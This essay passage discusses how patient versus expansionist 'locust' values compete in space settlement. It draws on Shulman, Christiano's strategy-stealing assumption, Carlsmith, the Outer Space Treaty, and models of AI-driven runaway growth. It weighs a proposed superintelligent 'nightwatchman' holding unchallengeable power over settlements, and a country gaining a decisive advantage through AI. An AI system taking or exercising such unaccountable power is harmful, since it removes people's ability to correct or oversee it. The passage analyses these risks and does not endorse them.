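Agents that can wait need not accept a smaller share. Carl Shulman applies his strategy of competing first and pursuing one's real goals later to space. He imagines one civilization that wants to fill the stars with happy lives and another, the "locusts", that wants only to spread. The first can spread almost exactly as fast until nothing is left to claim, and then turn to creating happy lives. The only extra load its ships need to carry is instructions for what to do afterward. Shulman suggests that this might slow them by one part in a trillion, which would put them about four days behind over ten billion light-years.

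Such a small handicap hardly matters, because our universe is expanding and most galaxies are moving out of reach. In an infinite universe, the faster ships would eventually surround the slower ones. Error-correcting codes should also keep the instructions from changing on the way.

The strategy is much harder for people than for ships. The slower bloc could keep its half by reinvesting as much as its rival for a century, but about four generations would have to live more frugally so that later ones could choose, and those later generations might have forgotten what the saving was for.

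Paul Christiano thinks that selection favors patience rather than selfishness. Suppose two investors start with equal savings and both earn 5 percent a year, but one spends 1 percent of her savings each year and the other spends 4 percent. After a century, the patient one owns 95 percent of their combined wealth because her faster growth compounds, which is also why the slower bloc fell behind. Christiano welcomes this because he expects people who care about the distant future to have fairly decent aims on the whole.

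The argument depends mostly on that expectation. But a movement that wants one creed to rule for ten thousand years can be as patient as any philanthropist, so patience gives bad values the same chance of keeping up as good ones. Conscientious people may also be slower to act, because they worry more about mistakes they cannot undo.

*Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (Carlsmith, 2025) examines when the approach fails. Under Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption", agents with good values can copy whatever their competitors do to gain resources, so they have no built-in disadvantage. The assumption looks reasonable against a rival that wants resources for some further purpose, even a pointless one such as making paper clips. If burning up a whole galaxy would make the next ships 1 percent faster, neither side would want to burn galaxies it could use, so both would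 gain from an agreement not to.

Locusts would refuse the agreement because they want to burn galaxies to go faster. An agent with any other goal must then either destroy what it hoped to use or fall behind. Carlsmith also lists more ordinary handicaps. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal, may have frail human bodies to protect, and may stop to think about whether their plans are right. He grants that his argument lets him pick the most difficult rival, and locusts might never arise if nobody creates them. But he thinks competition would gradually favor agents like them, since anyone who comes to value growth for its own sake gains a small advantage.

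He is also less sure than Bostrom that the result would be worthless. Locusts would need spaceships and great intelligence to compete, and if consciousness comes with any sophisticated mind, they would be conscious. He compares the possible outcome to nature, whose value people already disagree about. But he still thinks the best futures would require limits on locust-like values, though giving anyone the power to impose those limits would be dangerous.

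Defensive technology helps the patient strategy considerably, because it lets settlers stop racing and enjoy what they have once nothing is left to claim, instead of keeping up with their neighbors' weapons forever. A reader of the talk puts the chance that defense will have the advantage in space at perhaps 80 percent, and therefore expects unrestrained locusts to reduce the future's value by only about 20 percent. The estimate is a guess. The reasoning behind it is sound for territory that other agents reach first, but it leaves out whatever the locusts claim before anyone else arrives.

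### Rules for claiming what nobody owns

In April 1889 the US government opened about two million acres of Oklahoma to whoever got there first. Some 50,000 people waited at the borders for the noon start, while others, the "Sooners", had sneaked in early to take the best plots. When the government opened another part of Oklahoma in 1901, it held a lottery, and more than 160,000 people registered. The lottery removed the advantage of getting there first, but only among the people it included. Both times, the land was available because the government had pressed Native American nations to give it up.

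In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) accepts that rules could change the outcome in space. He writes that whether the winners strip their surroundings or use them sustainably depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

The existing rules are unclear. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate territory in space "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Common Wealth's *Star Wars* describes a dispute over whether the ban also covers private companies, and whether a company may own material it has removed from the ground. American law has allowed companies to own such material since 2015. A company could therefore use up an asteroid without claiming to own it.

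*What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends working toward a shared interpretation of the treaty that deals with such grabs. It offers Intelsat, the international satellite organization, as a precedent. Its founders began with interim agreements, opened negotiations on permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join an American-led project because the first terms were temporary. Governments might also accept provisional rules for space while the resources are still too remote for anyone to know who would gain most.

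The rules get harder to enforce once the ships have left. Strong defense makes this worse, because it protects a squatter who broke the rules and landed first as well as it protects a rightful owner. News of the violation might take millions of years to reach another galaxy, and nobody there would have much reason to commit large resources to an expedition.

Forethought therefore proposes that every ship leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to police the new settlement, with enough power to overrule everyone there. It would let no ship depart without a copy of itself and would enforce any limits on wasteful racing, but would otherwise leave people to govern themselves. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only a narrow code. A bad code might last forever, and if all the nightwatchmen were identical,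 one flaw would expose every settlement.

The plan might well end the race, but it would do so by placing an unchallengeable authority above everyone, and d/acc's supporters want defensive technology to make such an authority unnecessary. A treaty among roughly equal powers would suit them better, but it would have to work before the first ships left and hold afterward with no central authority to enforce it.

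### When growth becomes the power to conquer

The scenario assumes that neither bloc can conquer the other, but a large enough lead in growth could eventually let the richer bloc do so. If an attacker must outspend the defender ten to one, and both blocs spend the same share of their wealth on their forces, the faster-growing bloc reaches that ratio after 77 years. If the required ratio is a hundred to one, it takes 154 years. Making defense ten times as strong therefore gives the slower bloc another 77 years, and it needs a further tenfold improvement before that time runs out.

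AI could shorten these periods. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers economies in which output pays for AI and robots, which produce more output, so that growth keeps accelerating. It uses the formula

output at time t = Y ÷ (1 − kYt)

where Y is a country's starting output and k sets the pace. Let one country start with 60 units and another with 40, and choose k so that the leader's output would become infinite in year 60. Real growth would hit physical limits before then. The leader's share is 60 percent at the start, 80 percent in year 50 and 97 percent in year 59, although both countries follow the same law.

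Trade weakens this argument. Countries that trade freely grow more like one economy, so the rest of the world could stay ahead of any country that produced less than half of world output. The United States produces about a quarter. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could plausibly raise that share above half, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution.

Copying is the more serious obstacle. Followers can adopt inventions without repeating the research, and American companies would want to sell their AI to factories abroad. Stopping this would take a large, well-coordinated effort. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks would become rare once AI systems did the research, because hardly any people would know the secrets. The commenter thinks even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had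 a big enough head start and the others neither attacked it nor cut off its trade. Better defenses would remove the option of attack. RAND observes that debates over whether an early lead would last often rest on competing intuitions, and there is little other evidence yet.

Expanding into space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that was far ahead when it became possible to collect the rest could take most of it and keep it even after its rivals caught up in technology. It would then have a decisive advantage without breaking a treaty or attacking anyone, and it could switch the factories that built its energy collectors to making weapons at any time.

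The faster bloc might have little reason to attack the slower one for a long time. After a century, conquering the entire slower bloc would make the faster one about 5 percent richer, which is what it gains from a single year of peaceful growth. Attacking is hardly worth the trouble while there are still plenty of unclaimed resources. Once those run out, growth slows toward zero and agents can gain more only by taking each other's property. By then, a long race will have selected for agents that always want more.
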